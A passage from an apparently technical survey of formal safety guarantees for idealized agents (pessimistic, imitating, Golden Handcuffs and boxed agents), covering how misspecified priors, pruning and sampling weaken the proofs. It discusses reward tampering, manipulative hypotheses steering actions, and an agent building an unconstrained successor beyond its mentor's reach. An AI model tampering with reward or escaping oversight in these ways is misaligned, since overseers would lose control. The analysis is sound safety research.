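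At step 1,000 of one run, the mentor would have made one particular recommendation to the second client with probability 0.22, but one plausible policy gave it a probability of 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients need a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the mentor handled roughly 4% of the recommendations.

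The theorem guarantees far less than the agent achieved in these runs. If all policies start with equal weight, the theorem bounds the sum of cubed query probabilities at about $2 \times 10^{50}$, whereas the sum in these runs cannot have been much above 487. This comparison is not in the paper, but Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ "unfortunate" and suspect that better bounds may exist.

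The looseness carries over to their main safety result, which bounds the probability of any bad event in terms of its probability if the mentor always acted. It requires that the environment and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Write $s$ for the right-hand side of the query bound and $p$ for the event's probability under the mentor. Working through the proof shows that the bound over $t$ steps falls below 1 only if

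$$p < e^{-(t^2 s)^{1/3}}$$

In the toy problem, $p$ would have to be below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{16}}$ even for a single step. The result is therefore informative about events the mentor would never cause, but almost uninformative about events that are merely very unlikely.

As with the pessimistic agent, letting only the mentor act for a period could raise the weight of the true policy and allow a larger $\alpha$. This works well if many wrong policies soon make wrong predictions, but badly if they err one at a time. Researchers dispute how many queries manipulative hypotheses could force by erring one at a time.

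Unlike AIXI, the imitator can be computable. Cohen and colleagues point out that a computer can in principle carry out the whole rule if the imitator's class contains only programs that run in linear time. That does not make the imitator practical. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as a reference policy for keeping reinforcement learning in check, but still describes it as intractable.

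### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to reward maximization but replace the worst-case rule with a simpler mechanism. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, for a large number $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

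The agent normally follows the policy that is optimal for its Bayes mixture. A mentor takes over for a step whenever the predicted value of this policy is $-1$ or less. Mentors also take over at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for stretches that slowly grow longer. These random stretches let the agent learn what the mentors' strategies are worth.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a regret of order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, a rate of learning that Cohen and Hutter did not have. For any small margin $\varepsilon$, the expected number of the first $T$ steps at which the agent falls short of its best mentor by that margin grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. As a share of all steps, this shrinks to zero. The expected number of safety overrides over the agent's entire life is also finite, at most

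$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future.

### Novelty as stopping complexity

The safety theorem needs a measure of how new a situation is, and it uses stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, as it unfolds, and halts at exactly that moment. If a door has just opened for the first time, the program can be "halt when the door first opens", so the complexity is low. On an ordinary day that resembles a thousand others, the program has to count days or pick out some obscure detail, so the complexity is higher.

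For every model that fits the history, the universal prior also includes a variant that runs a halting program alongside it. Once that program halts, the variant predicts a reward of $-L$ forever. If the program halts only now, the variant has predicted the past as well as the original, so the data have not reduced its weight relative to the original's. The total posterior probability of endless punishment from now on is therefore at least a constant times $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the stopping complexity. When $L$ is large compared with $2^k$, even this small probability lowers the predicted value to $-1$, and a mentor takes over.

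The same reasoning applies to actions. The optimizing policy acts only if its value is above $-1$, so it cannot be about to take an action that would itself create such a moment. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that checks whether $E$ has just happened. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, then the optimizing policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does. The constant depends on the programming language but not on the event or the environment. Ebtekar and Cohen do not give its value.

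This improves on the pessimistic agent in two ways. The requirement does not include $w(\mu)$, because every model that fits the history has its own punishing variants, whereas the earlier proof relied on a variant of the truth alone. The protection also fades gradually after the first occurrence. The optimizing policy can cause $E$ for the $n$-th time only if

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

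so if $L$ is a thousand times the minimum, a mentor has to bring about each of the first 36 occurrences.

The same formula implies a delay that Ebtekar and Cohen do not calculate. The event "someone takes an action" has a very short description, and it happens for the $t$-th time at step $t$. If the designers choose $L$ to cover events that take 40 bits to describe, the optimizing policy cannot act at all for about the first billion steps. This estimate ignores the few bits needed to describe the event.

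The performance guarantee also weakens quickly as $L$ grows. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls over $T$ steps, and one term of the bound is $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$. No shortfall exceeds 1, so the sum cannot exceed $T$. The bound is therefore informative only when $T$ is above roughly $216\,L^6$, which is about $2 \times 10^{20}$ steps for $L = 1{,}000$. Real performance may be much better, as it was for the imitator. However, Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and they say experiments will be needed to find a workable balance between performance and safety.

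### The premises

The proofs for the three agents depend on realizability in different ways. The pessimistic agent's proof requires the true environment to be in its class, since the weight of $\mu_E$ comes from that of $\mu$. The imitator's proof requires only the mentor's true policy to be in its class, which is easier to satisfy in one respect. The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* points out that an imitator can be bigger than the person it models, whereas a world-model may have to include the agent itself. Cohen and colleagues still call the assumption infeasible in many realistic settings. They think it plausible that if the imitator's best available model rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they have not proved this.

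The proofs of the Golden Handcuffs agent's performance and of the limit on overrides assume realizability, but its safety proof does not. The safety proof holds for every history to which the mixture gives positive probability, whatever produced it. Ebtekar and Cohen do not stress this point, but it matters for approximations because a smaller model class is likely to leave out the true world.

The proofs for both reward maximizers also require a class of world-models that contains the event-penalizing ones. The universal class always does, because any two programs can be combined into a slightly longer one. Cohen and Hutter obtain the same property for classes with limits on time and memory. For example, if the class contains every world-model that runs in polynomial time, the theorem covers every event that a program can check in polynomial time. A class chosen for its speed need not have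 this property.

These models must influence the decision as well as belong to the class. In the earlier example, $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of $2^{-120}$, so any method that ignores models with less than a billionth of the total weight would discard it. The Golden Handcuffs agent has no explicit cutoff, but its safety depends on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, so dropping the unlikely models would remove its reason for caution. The imitator has to keep considering the mentor's true policy even when many others rank higher.

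The two reward maximizers also need nearly exact planning. The pessimistic agent must recognize that an action has a worst-case value of zero and find a better one if one exists. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, an error in the predicted value could prevent an override. The imitator doesn't need such planning because it predicts actions without comparing their consequences.

Finally, the mentor must be safe, including in situations that the agent has helped to create. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this concern, noting that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The theorem rules this out only if building the successor involves an event that is both simple enough and new enough.

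### Excluding models and retaining them

The agents in this section are safe because they retain certain models, whereas the boxed agent's safety depends on its prior keeping certain models out of the top position. For example, the boxed agent's designers had to ensure that a model in which reward is the number in a memory cell would rank below a benign one. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a pessimistic agent could keep both. The memory-cell model would assign a high value to tampering with the reward, but a model in which reward tracks the operators' satisfaction would assign it a low one, and the agent would act on the lower value. They present this as an informal argument and ask readers to demand more rigor from such reassurances.

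Retaining models also carries a risk, because any model in the pessimistic agent's set can block an action by predicting low reward for it. A manipulative hypothesis could block every action except the one it favored, and the agent would never collect the data that would refute the hypothesis. The safety theorem still rules out simple unprecedented events, but it does not prevent a hypothesis from influencing which familiar actions the agent takes. This possibility follows from the worst-case rule, though Cohen and Hutter do not discuss it.

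The same approximation can therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Planning with only the MAP model is part of the boxed agent's design, but it turns a pessimistic agent into an ordinary reward maximizer, because with one model there is no worst case to consider. A richer model class gives the pessimistic agent warnings about more events, but it also gives the boxed agent more non-benign models that its prior has to exclude.

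## What happens when the model class leaves out the truth?

Anyone who builds a runnable agent has to shrink its model class, and the smaller class will almost certainly leave out the true environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) explains that the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it, so a class that contained an exact description of the world would be too large to compute with.

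Bayes' rule works the same way in such a class. Suppose the percepts are independent draws from a true distribution $P^*$. After $n$ of them, the weights of any two models compare as follows:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{w(\nu_1 \mid h)}{w(\nu_2 \mid h)} \;\to\; D(P^* \,\|\, \nu_2) - D(P^* \,\|\, \nu_1)$$

Here $D(P^* \,\|\, \nu)$ is the relative entropy, the average of $\log(P^*(x)/\nu(x))$ over percepts drawn from $P^*$. It measures how much worse $\nu$ predicts, per percept, than the truth. In a finite class, the weight therefore concentrates on the model with the lowest relative entropy on the data seen. That model may still be bad, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

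The imitator's restaurant problem gives a simple example, although the paper does not discuss it. Every policy in the imitator's class includes each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Suppose one client never wants a Michelin star, so the true probability is 0. Each answer the mentor gives for this client doubles the weight of the policies with 1/3 relative to those with 2/3, and the first answer rules out the policies with 1. After 47 answers the ratio exceeds $10^{14}$, so at $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ only the policies with 1/3 still count as plausible. These all give the star the same probability, so the imitator has no reason to ask about it. It keeps recommending starred restaurants to this client a third of the time.

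One guarantee still holds, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof of it. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any model $\nu$ in the class by at most $\log(1/w(\nu))$. (Log loss is the sum of $\log(1/p)$ over the probabilities $p$ given to what actually happened.) But this bounds the mixture's loss only relative to the best model in the class. In the restaurant example, the best policy loses about 0.58 bits on every answer forever, whereas the total error would be finite if the class contained the truth.

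### When the closest model does not win

In an infinite class, the weight may not even concentrate on the model closest to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrated this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* with the standard task of fitting a curve through noisy points. Their models are polynomials of different degrees, and each assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

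The data violate the assumption that the noise is equally strong everywhere. Each point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, $X$ is a random number between $-1$ and $1$, and $Y$ is pure noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly $(0, 0)$. The closest model in the class is the flat line $Y = 0$, which is also the simplest and has substantial prior weight. With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, the Bayesian average is still a wiggly curve that predicts badly, even though the points at $(0, 0)$ lie exactly on the flat line and should help. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the data grew. When they made the noise equally strong everywhere, ordinary Bayesian updating did very well.

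This happens because a mixture can predict with less noise at $X = 0$ than elsewhere, even though no single model in it does. Averaging many complicated curves that all pass close to $(0,0)$ and spread out away from it gives a narrow prediction at zero and a broad one elsewhere. The average then has a lower log loss than the best single model, and Bayes' rule favors low log loss.

Grünwald and van Ommen address the problem by raising each likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below 1, so that the data count for less. Their method chooses the power from the data, and about 0.4 worked in this example. They leave open how often the problem occurs in real data. They also found that when the complexity of the models has a fixed limit, ordinary updating eventually recovers, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. Still, the example is worrying for any safety proof that relies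 on a prior to keep the weight on complicated models low.

### Which theorems stop

The boxed agent loses the most, because Eventual Benignity and the proof that the agent matches its mentor both require the model class to contain the truth.

A stronger memory penalty (a smaller $\beta$) would not help, because it would only delay the point at which a non-benign model that predicts better overtakes the best benign one. Suppose $\beta = 2^{-1007}$, as before, and a non-benign model needs ten more memory cells than the best benign model but predicts 0.01 bits better per step. It starts 10,070 bits behind and overtakes the benign model after about a million steps.

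The theorem that the mentor's policy stays plausible no longer applies to the imitator, and neither does anything that depends on it. As the restaurant example shows, the imitator can then take an action the mentor would never take, without asking.

If the model class leaves out the true environment, the Golden Handcuffs agent loses its bounds on regret and on the number of safety overrides, so it might perform badly or keep calling its mentors forever. Its safety theorem does not depend on the true environment being in the class, but Ebtekar and Cohen prove it only for the universal class, which includes punishing variants.

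The pessimistic agent's published theorem also no longer applies, because its failure probability has $w(\mu)$ in the denominator. However, the idea behind the Golden Handcuffs proof can repair it. Neither paper gives the following argument, but it uses only their lemmas.

Suppose that the prior weights programs by length, so that adding the clause "once $E$ happens, predict zero reward forever" to a program multiplies its weight by at least some constant $c$. As before, no data collected before $E$ can change the ratio between the two versions' weights. Added up over all programs, the event-penalizing versions therefore always hold at least a share $c$ of the posterior. The set of models that the agent considers leaves out less than $1-\beta$. If

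$$1 - \beta \;\le\; c$$

then it cannot leave out all of them. At least one remains, and by the reasoning of the published proof, one is enough to keep the agent from being the first to cause $E$, whatever process produces the data.

This requirement is also much milder. In the earlier example, where the clause takes 20 bits, $1-\beta$ has to be about $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-38}$. But the argument cannot restore the guarantee of competence, because the proofs that the agent matches its mentor and eventually stops deferring still require the model class to contain the truth. An agent with a poor class might therefore be safe only because it never stops deferring to the mentor.

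### The class must contain the warnings

The rescue still requires the class to be closed, meaning that for each model $\nu$ it also contains the event-penalizing version $\nu_E$. Cohen and Hutter remark that their theorem extends to any class closed in this way for the events in question.

Counting steps shows why their polynomial-time class is closed. Let $\nu$ take at most $t^3$ steps to produce its first $t$ percepts, and let a check for $E$ at time $k$ take at most $k^2$ steps. All the checks up to time $t$ take at most $t \cdot t^2 = t^3$ steps, so $\nu_E$ takes at most about $2t^3$, which is still polynomial. A linear-time class is also closed, but only for events that can be checked each time within a fixed number of steps, however long the history is.

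The fixed limits of real computers break closure. If every model may use at most a million steps per prediction, a model that uses all of them has none left for an extra clause. The most detailed models, which may well predict best, would then lack warnings. Designers could avoid this by reserving some steps for the clause, for example by allowing 900,000 for the model and 100,000 for the clause.

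A class of context trees, the kind that the program MC-AIXI-CTW uses, fails in another way. A tree of depth $D$ predicts the next symbol from the last $D$ symbols only. Imagine an agent that controls a tank and at each step either adds water ($a$) or waits ($w$). The third addition before anyone drains the tank makes it overflow. For simplicity, let the record contain only these actions, and let each model predict the reward of an action from that action and the four symbols before it. Compare two histories since the last draining, each followed by another $a$:

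- $w\,w\,w\,w\,w\,w$, where adding water is harmless.
- $a\,a\,w\,w\,w\,w$, where adding water causes the overflow.

In both cases the last four symbols are $w\,w\,w\,w$, so every model in the class must predict the same reward. The agent has received a good reward in the harmless situation many times, so any model that predicted zero reward there has already lost its weight. No surviving model predicts zero reward for the overflow, so the agent adds the water, however pessimistic it is. Looking back six symbols would distinguish these two histories, but for any $D$, waiting $D$ times in a row hides the earlier additions.

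Recognizing the event is harder than remembering it afterwards. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above zero, so if the recent record includes rewards, a tree can treat a zero reward as the signal to keep predicting zero.

### Can a class be too weak to manipulate?

A weak class also has an advantage over the class of all programs, which always includes models that match the truth up to any chosen moment and then diverge from it. A context tree is a table with one entry for each recent context. It runs no program, so it cannot contain a simulated civilization or any other reasoner. It also cannot count visits, so it cannot predict well for a thousand visits to a context and then change its prediction on the next one. A wrong prediction can go undetected only in contexts the agent has not encountered.

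But an agent with such a class can model very little. The question is whether a richer class could model the world well and still exclude manipulative hypotheses. One proposal is to penalize slow programs, since a program that simulates a whole universe takes an enormous number of steps. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) introduced a prior of this kind.

The protection this gives depends on the size of the penalty. In a common version, a program of $\ell$ bits that takes $t$ steps gets weight $2^{-\ell}/t$, so its running time adds only $\log_2 t$ bits to the penalty for its length. Suppose that simulating a universe takes $10^{50}$ steps and predicting the same data directly takes $10^{12}$. Running time then adds about 166 bits to the simulation's penalty and about 40 to the direct predictor's. If the direct predictor's program is more than 126 bits longer, the simulation still has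 the greater weight. These step counts are invented, but a logarithmic penalty is small compared with the length of any detailed model.

Speed priors are also too slow to use. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved that their version predicts data from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Computing the prior takes up to doubly exponential time, and a function such as $2^{2^n}$ exceeds $10^{300}$ steps at $n = 10$. They also proved that neither their version nor Schmidhuber's is computable in polynomial time. Schmidhuber's version can predict deterministic sequences, but they left open whether it can also predict random ones.

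A strict limit on running time is a stronger measure because it rules out hypotheses that simulate a universe. The main reply is that a manipulative hypothesis does not need to simulate one. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano suggested that the simplest program that predicts well on a given computer would probably reason about which aspects of reality matter for prediction, then focus on those. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, noted that a manipulative hypothesis must itself be an efficient algorithm. An efficient reasoner with its own goals can meet the time limit as easily as an honest predictor.

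This reply is strongest for classes of middling size. Suppose a time limit admits a good reasoner but excludes the true environment. The reasoner may then be the best predictor in the class, and the weight will concentrate on it. In the class of all programs, the true environment would predict at least as well as the reasoner and outweigh it once the reasoner made a false prediction. In the time-limited class, the next-best model may have so little weight that one false prediction by the reasoner makes little difference. Nobody has shown where this middle range begins or ends.

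Kosoy proposed a prior that tries to combine the two kinds of penalty. It first samples a hypothesis by program length to represent the laws of physics, which may be short but slow to run. It then passes the output through a random finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, to represent the rule that turns physics into the agent's observations. This rule may be long but must require little computation. A simulated civilization would otherwise gain an advantage by providing a short description of where the agent's data come from, but under this prior the length of such a description adds almost no penalty to any hypothesis.

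One commenter worried about a "giant" universe that runs every possible program and leaves the automaton to pick one out. Kosoy answered that to pick out a particular $n$-bit program, an automaton needs about $n$ specific states, which a random automaton contains with probability far below $2^{-n}$. Christiano remained uneasy because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in a hand-written prior. Kosoy replied that most flaws would favor the truth and the attacker about equally, but neither view has been proved.

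### A true model that leaves out the computer

Realizability also seems to require a world-model that contains the agent itself. Cohen answers this in an aside in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If the walls of the computer do not break while the agent runs, then "the actual world" and "the world outside the computer, given that its walls do not break" qualify equally as the true world-model, because both give the right probabilities for what the agent observes. The second does not need to describe the inside of the computer, because it can take the agent's actions as given.

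The argument is sound and removes the regress if the hardware stays intact, but the agent's own actions may affect whether it does. Suppose an action destroys the computer half the time and otherwise gives a reward of 1. A model that assumes an intact computer predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. Each time the computer survives, this model's weight doubles relative to that of a model that includes the risk. An agent that planned with the first model would have no reason to protect its hardware. This example is not Cohen's, and it falls outside the case the argument covers.

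The rest of the world also remains too large to model, and it may contain other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate this difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's has to be outside it, so Alice's assumption about Bob is false. Leaving one's own computer out of the model does not help, because the rest of the world still includes Bob.

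### Describing only part of the world

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism gives up the idea that a hypothesis has to describe everything. An ordinary world-model gives one probability distribution for each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis $M$ gives a convex set of distributions, and the environment may choose any of them at each step, even in response to the agent's past behavior. The agent values an action by the worst distribution in the set:

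$$\max_{a}\; \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{P}[r]$$

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the people around it are too complicated to describe this way. A hypothesis can be precise about the objects and allow a wide range of behavior for the people. For example, it might specify only that one way of carrying a tray yields an average reward of at least 0.7, whatever the people do. Such a hypothesis can be true even if no model in the class describes the people. Realizability then requires only that some partial description in the class is correct.

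The learner's regret is how much worse it does than someone who knew the correct partial description but not the environment's choices. Appel and Kosoy characterized the classes for which regret over $T$ rounds can be kept to order $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha < 1$. They also proved bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ for two special cases, but their algorithms are not efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak found the first case that can be learned efficiently, in which unknown linear equations constrain the average outcome of each action. The learner estimates which average outcomes are possible and picks the action with the best worst case under that estimate. While the observed averages fit the estimate, the reward is nearly as good as predicted. When they don't fit, the learner widens the estimate, which can happen only about $\log T$ times. It never has to discover possible averages that the environment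 doesn't produce. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

The efficient case is narrow because actions and outcomes both have to come from round balls. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. The problem is also NP-hard if the actions form a general polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

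*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent, a proof of concept on small problems that involve decisions without a changing state. In a test environment whose uncertainty could not sensibly be described with probabilities, the agent had lower worst-case regret than conventional agents.

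In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said he was "fairly uncertain" whether infra-Bayesianism would handle the case where the truth is missing from the model class. He also asked whether anyone knew how to write an efficient algorithm that considered enough hypotheses to include the right one. Kosoy had several ideas but said they were nowhere near a solution. Later results resolve part of Christiano's doubt by showing that learning from partial descriptions is possible in general and efficient in at least one case. They do not yet cover hypotheses rich enough to include a reasoner, which was the case he had in mind.

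They are not safety theorems either. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is optimistic under uncertainty. If its estimate allows no outcome for some action, it tries that action to learn. This is harmless in their setting, where every round starts afresh. Where a single action can do permanent damage, the learner would need something like the mentor in Kosoy's separate work on delegative reinforcement learning.

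## What happens when only a few hypotheses are kept?

Even if the model class contains the true environment and the event-penalizing version of every model, a runnable agent cannot run every model in the class, because running each one takes time and memory. It can instead sample models from the posterior, keep those with the highest weights, or search for one good model and ignore the rest.

Cohen and Hutter expect the pessimistic agent to benefit from any good heuristic that researchers find for Bayesian reasoning. But researchers usually judge these heuristics by how well they predict, and the event-penalizing models add nothing to prediction until the event happens. If a heuristic drops those models, no test on past data will reveal the loss.

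### A warning that drops out

In the following invented example, the data have ruled out all but three world-models. These three have predicted every percept so far with certainty, so each still has its prior weight, and dividing that weight by the total of 0.13 gives its posterior. The agent can repeat a familiar action or try a new one that would cause an unprecedented event, such as taking over the source of its reward. The last two columns show the value each model predicts for these two actions.

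| World-model | Weight | Posterior | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.10 | 10/13 ≈ 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Manipulative | 0.02 | 2/13 ≈ 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Event-penalizing | 0.01 | 1/13 ≈ 0.08 | 0.6 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0.95$, the top two models cover only 0.92 of the posterior, so the pessimistic agent adds the event-penalizing model. This gives the new action a worst-case value of 0, and the agent prefers the familiar action. At $\beta = 0.90$, the top two models are enough. The new action's worst-case value is then 0.8, and the agent prefers it even though it causes the event.

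A manipulative model can make the agent less cautious by taking up part of the posterior, even though the worst-case rule ignores its optimistic predictions. At $\beta = 0.92$, the manipulative model and the truth together just cover the required fraction, so the agent drops the warning. Without the manipulative model, the truth would have a posterior of 10/11, or about 0.91, so the agent would have to add the warning.

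Losing warnings also makes the agent look better, because it calls the mentor less often. So designers who tune an approximation for high reward and few calls would tend to remove the models that the safety proof needs.

### Why pruning removes the warnings first

A model that adds a penalty for some event to an existing model fits the data no better than the original, and its program is one clause longer, so it always ranks below the original. If memory runs out, the agent therefore drops the penalizing model before the original and loses the warning about the event.

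Pruning also removes manipulative hypotheses of the same form, which consist of the truth plus a clause that changes a later prediction. This helps the boxed agent, which needs such models to stay out of the top position. But the hypotheses that worried Christiano and Xu have shorter programs than an honest model of the same data, so pruning by length would keep them. Pruning therefore removes the warnings much more reliably than it removes manipulative hypotheses.

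Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that prunes models without losing any the agent needs. It checks models in order of prior weight and multiplies each prior weight by the probability the model gave to the history. This product can't exceed the prior weight, so the algorithm can stop once the checked models would cover a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior even if every unchecked model had predicted the history perfectly.

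This certificate takes a lot of computation. Suppose the history includes 100 fair coin flips and no model checked so far predicts them better than chance. The scores of those models then add up to at most $2^{-100}$. At $\beta = 0.95$, the algorithm cannot stop until the prior weight of the unchecked models is below a nineteenth of that sum, so it has to check every model with a prior weight above about $2^{-104}$. A program of about 104 bits could list the outcomes of the flips, and the algorithm has to check whether one does. Each further random bit in the history adds one bit to the length of the programs it must check. Practical methods omit the certificate, so they provide no way to determine what they have missed.

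### Drawing models at random

An agent could instead take the worst case over models drawn at random from its posterior. In the example above, each draw misses the event-penalizing model with probability 12/13, so $n$ draws all miss it with probability $(12/13)^n$. This probability is 0.45 for 10 draws, 0.09 for 30 and 0.008 for 60. To have a 95% chance of including a rarer model, with a posterior weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent needs about three million draws.

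The theorem about unprecedented events covers the agent's whole life, whereas these probabilities cover a single decision. An agent that makes 60 new draws at every step has a 56% chance of missing the warning at least once in 100 steps. To keep the chance of any miss below 1% over a million steps, it needs about 230 draws per step in the example, and about 19 million for a model of weight $2^{-20}$. The number of draws needed per step grows only slowly with the length of the agent's life, but doubles each time the model's weight is halved.

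Sampling has one advantage over retaining the top models. As the previous section argued, the event-penalizing versions of all programs together hold at least a fixed share $c$ of the posterior until the event happens, and drawing any one of them is enough. So if the clause for the event takes 20 bits, about three million draws give a 95% chance of including at least one, however little weight the truth has. If the agent had to draw the truth's own event-penalizing version, and the truth had a weight of $2^{-100}$, it would need about $4 \times 10^{36}$ draws for the same chance. Retaining the top models lacks this advantage, because thousands of low-ranking event-penalizing versions can all fall below the cutoff.

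The agent could also construct the warnings itself. It could check each of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 bits, with a time limit on each check, and attach every one that works as a clause to its best model. Any action that causes an event described by one of these clauses for the first time would then have a worst-case value of zero, as the published proof requires. This design follows from the proof, but Cohen and Hutter do not propose it. It would also be extremely cautious, since some of the clauses would concern only the time step.

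Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent samples models only when it decides whether to defer. If it misses a model there, it loses a chance to learn, but leaving one out of the worst-case calculation could cause a catastrophe.

### Searching for one good model

The boxed agent plans with a single model, so keeping only a few hypotheses does not remove any warnings it would have used. Its proof requires the exact MAP model, which no practical search is guaranteed to find, but the theorem can tolerate a limited error. The following derivation combines published lemmas but appears in neither paper.

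Suppose the search always returns a model whose posterior weight is at least $1/k$ of the highest, for some fixed $k$. As before, let $\rho$ be the weighted average of all models that use more memory than the true environment $\mu$. If the search returns one of these heavy models, $\rho$ must have at least $1/k$ of the posterior weight of $\mu$, which means that

$$\frac{\rho(h)}{\mu(h)} \;\ge\; \frac{w(\mu)}{k\,w(\rho)}$$

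The fair-game bound that Cohen and colleagues use in Lemma 1 then limits the probability that this keeps happening to

$$\frac{k\,w(\rho)}{w(\mu)}$$

which is $k$ times the original bound. The designers can make up for this by dividing the memory penalty $\beta$ by $k$. In the earlier example, a search that may be off by a factor of 1,000 would need a $\beta$ of about $2^{-1017}$ instead of $2^{-1007}$.

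Eventual Benignity also needs the chosen model to be accurate, but the result Cohen and colleagues cite covers only the exact MAP model. Cohen and Hutter's Merging of Top Opinions lemma covers the smallest set of top models that together hold some fixed fraction of the posterior, such as 99%. With probability 1, every model in the set is $\varepsilon$-accurate from some point onwards, as the benignity proof requires.

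The argument also requires the search result to belong to such a set. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the weight of the truth always stays above some positive number $m$. The best model therefore has weight at least $m$, and the search result has at least $m/k$. A top set that covers a fraction $1 - m/k$ of the posterior leaves out less than $m/k$ in total, so it must include the search result. The search result therefore becomes accurate, and the rest of the benignity proof holds, given its other premises.

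The argument fails if $k$ grows with the data. This is a serious restriction because learning algorithms tend to make some error on every prediction, and these errors add up. To stay within a factor of 1,000 (about ten bits) of the best model over a million predictions, a search can lose at most 0.00001 bits per prediction on average. In the earlier example with $\beta = 2^{-1007}$, the original bound on failure was about $2^{-7}$. If the search loses 0.001 bits per prediction, $k$ reaches $2^7$ after 7,000 predictions, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

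A smaller $\beta$ only postpones this, as it did when the class left out the truth. With the numbers used there, the theorem allows a search that loses 0.01 bits per step to return the memory-cell model after about a million steps, though such a search might never make that mistake.

The agent also cannot easily check that its search is good enough. It could use the same kind of certificate as the pessimistic agent, but tolerating a factor of 1,000 shortens the programs it has to check by only ten bits.

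If the boxed agent sampled one model from the posterior in each episode, its theorem would fail, because the memory-cell model would always have some chance of being drawn and the agent would use it infinitely often over an infinite life. This failure would hardly matter. If the memory-cell model needs ten more memory cells than the true model, the chance of drawing it in any one episode would be around $2^{-10070}$ at $\beta = 2^{-1007}$.

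Exploration is a bigger problem for an agent that stores only one model. The boxed agent calculates how much it expects to learn from its mentor using its full posterior over world-models and mentor policies. An agent with one model of each has no uncertainty about either, so it expects to learn nothing and never calls the mentor. The benignity proof still applies, because it holds for any policy, but the proof that the agent eventually earns as much reward as the mentor no longer applies. An agent that plans with one model therefore needs another way to estimate what it doesn't know.

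### How many questions must an imitator ask?

The only hypothesis the conservative imitator needs to keep is the mentor's true policy. A computer that can run 10,000 policies can handle an $\alpha$ of $10^{-4}$. But with this $\alpha$, the theorem requires the true policy to have a prior weight above 1% for a failure probability of 1%.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described what could happen otherwise. Suppose there are $10^{10}$ candidate policies with equal weight, and all except the true one behave well until the mentor is distracted, then choose the same action, which kills the mentor. At $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the imitator considers 10,000 policies, which have a one in a million chance of including the true one. If the true one is missing, the policies all agree, so the imitator doesn't ask the mentor. At $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, it considers every policy,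 and because the true one disagrees with the rest, it asks. The commenter accepted that the published rule handles this case if $\alpha$ is small enough.

But a small $\alpha$ may require a very large number of questions. Christiano gave an example with $N$ hypotheses about the mentor, only one of them true, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. In each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is the true one in only one decision, where the others predict a catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask about all $N$. If the hypotheses start with equal weight, the number of questions is 1 divided by the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For a realistic model of a person, that number would be astronomical.

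Cohen accepted the conclusion and said that the bound he had proved was even worse. He explained that the total error of a full Bayesian mixture grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the truth, whereas the error of a predictor that uses only the MAP model can grow with $1/w$, which is exponentially larger. If a thousand false models rank above the truth and each fails at a different step, the MAP predictor can make a thousand mistakes.

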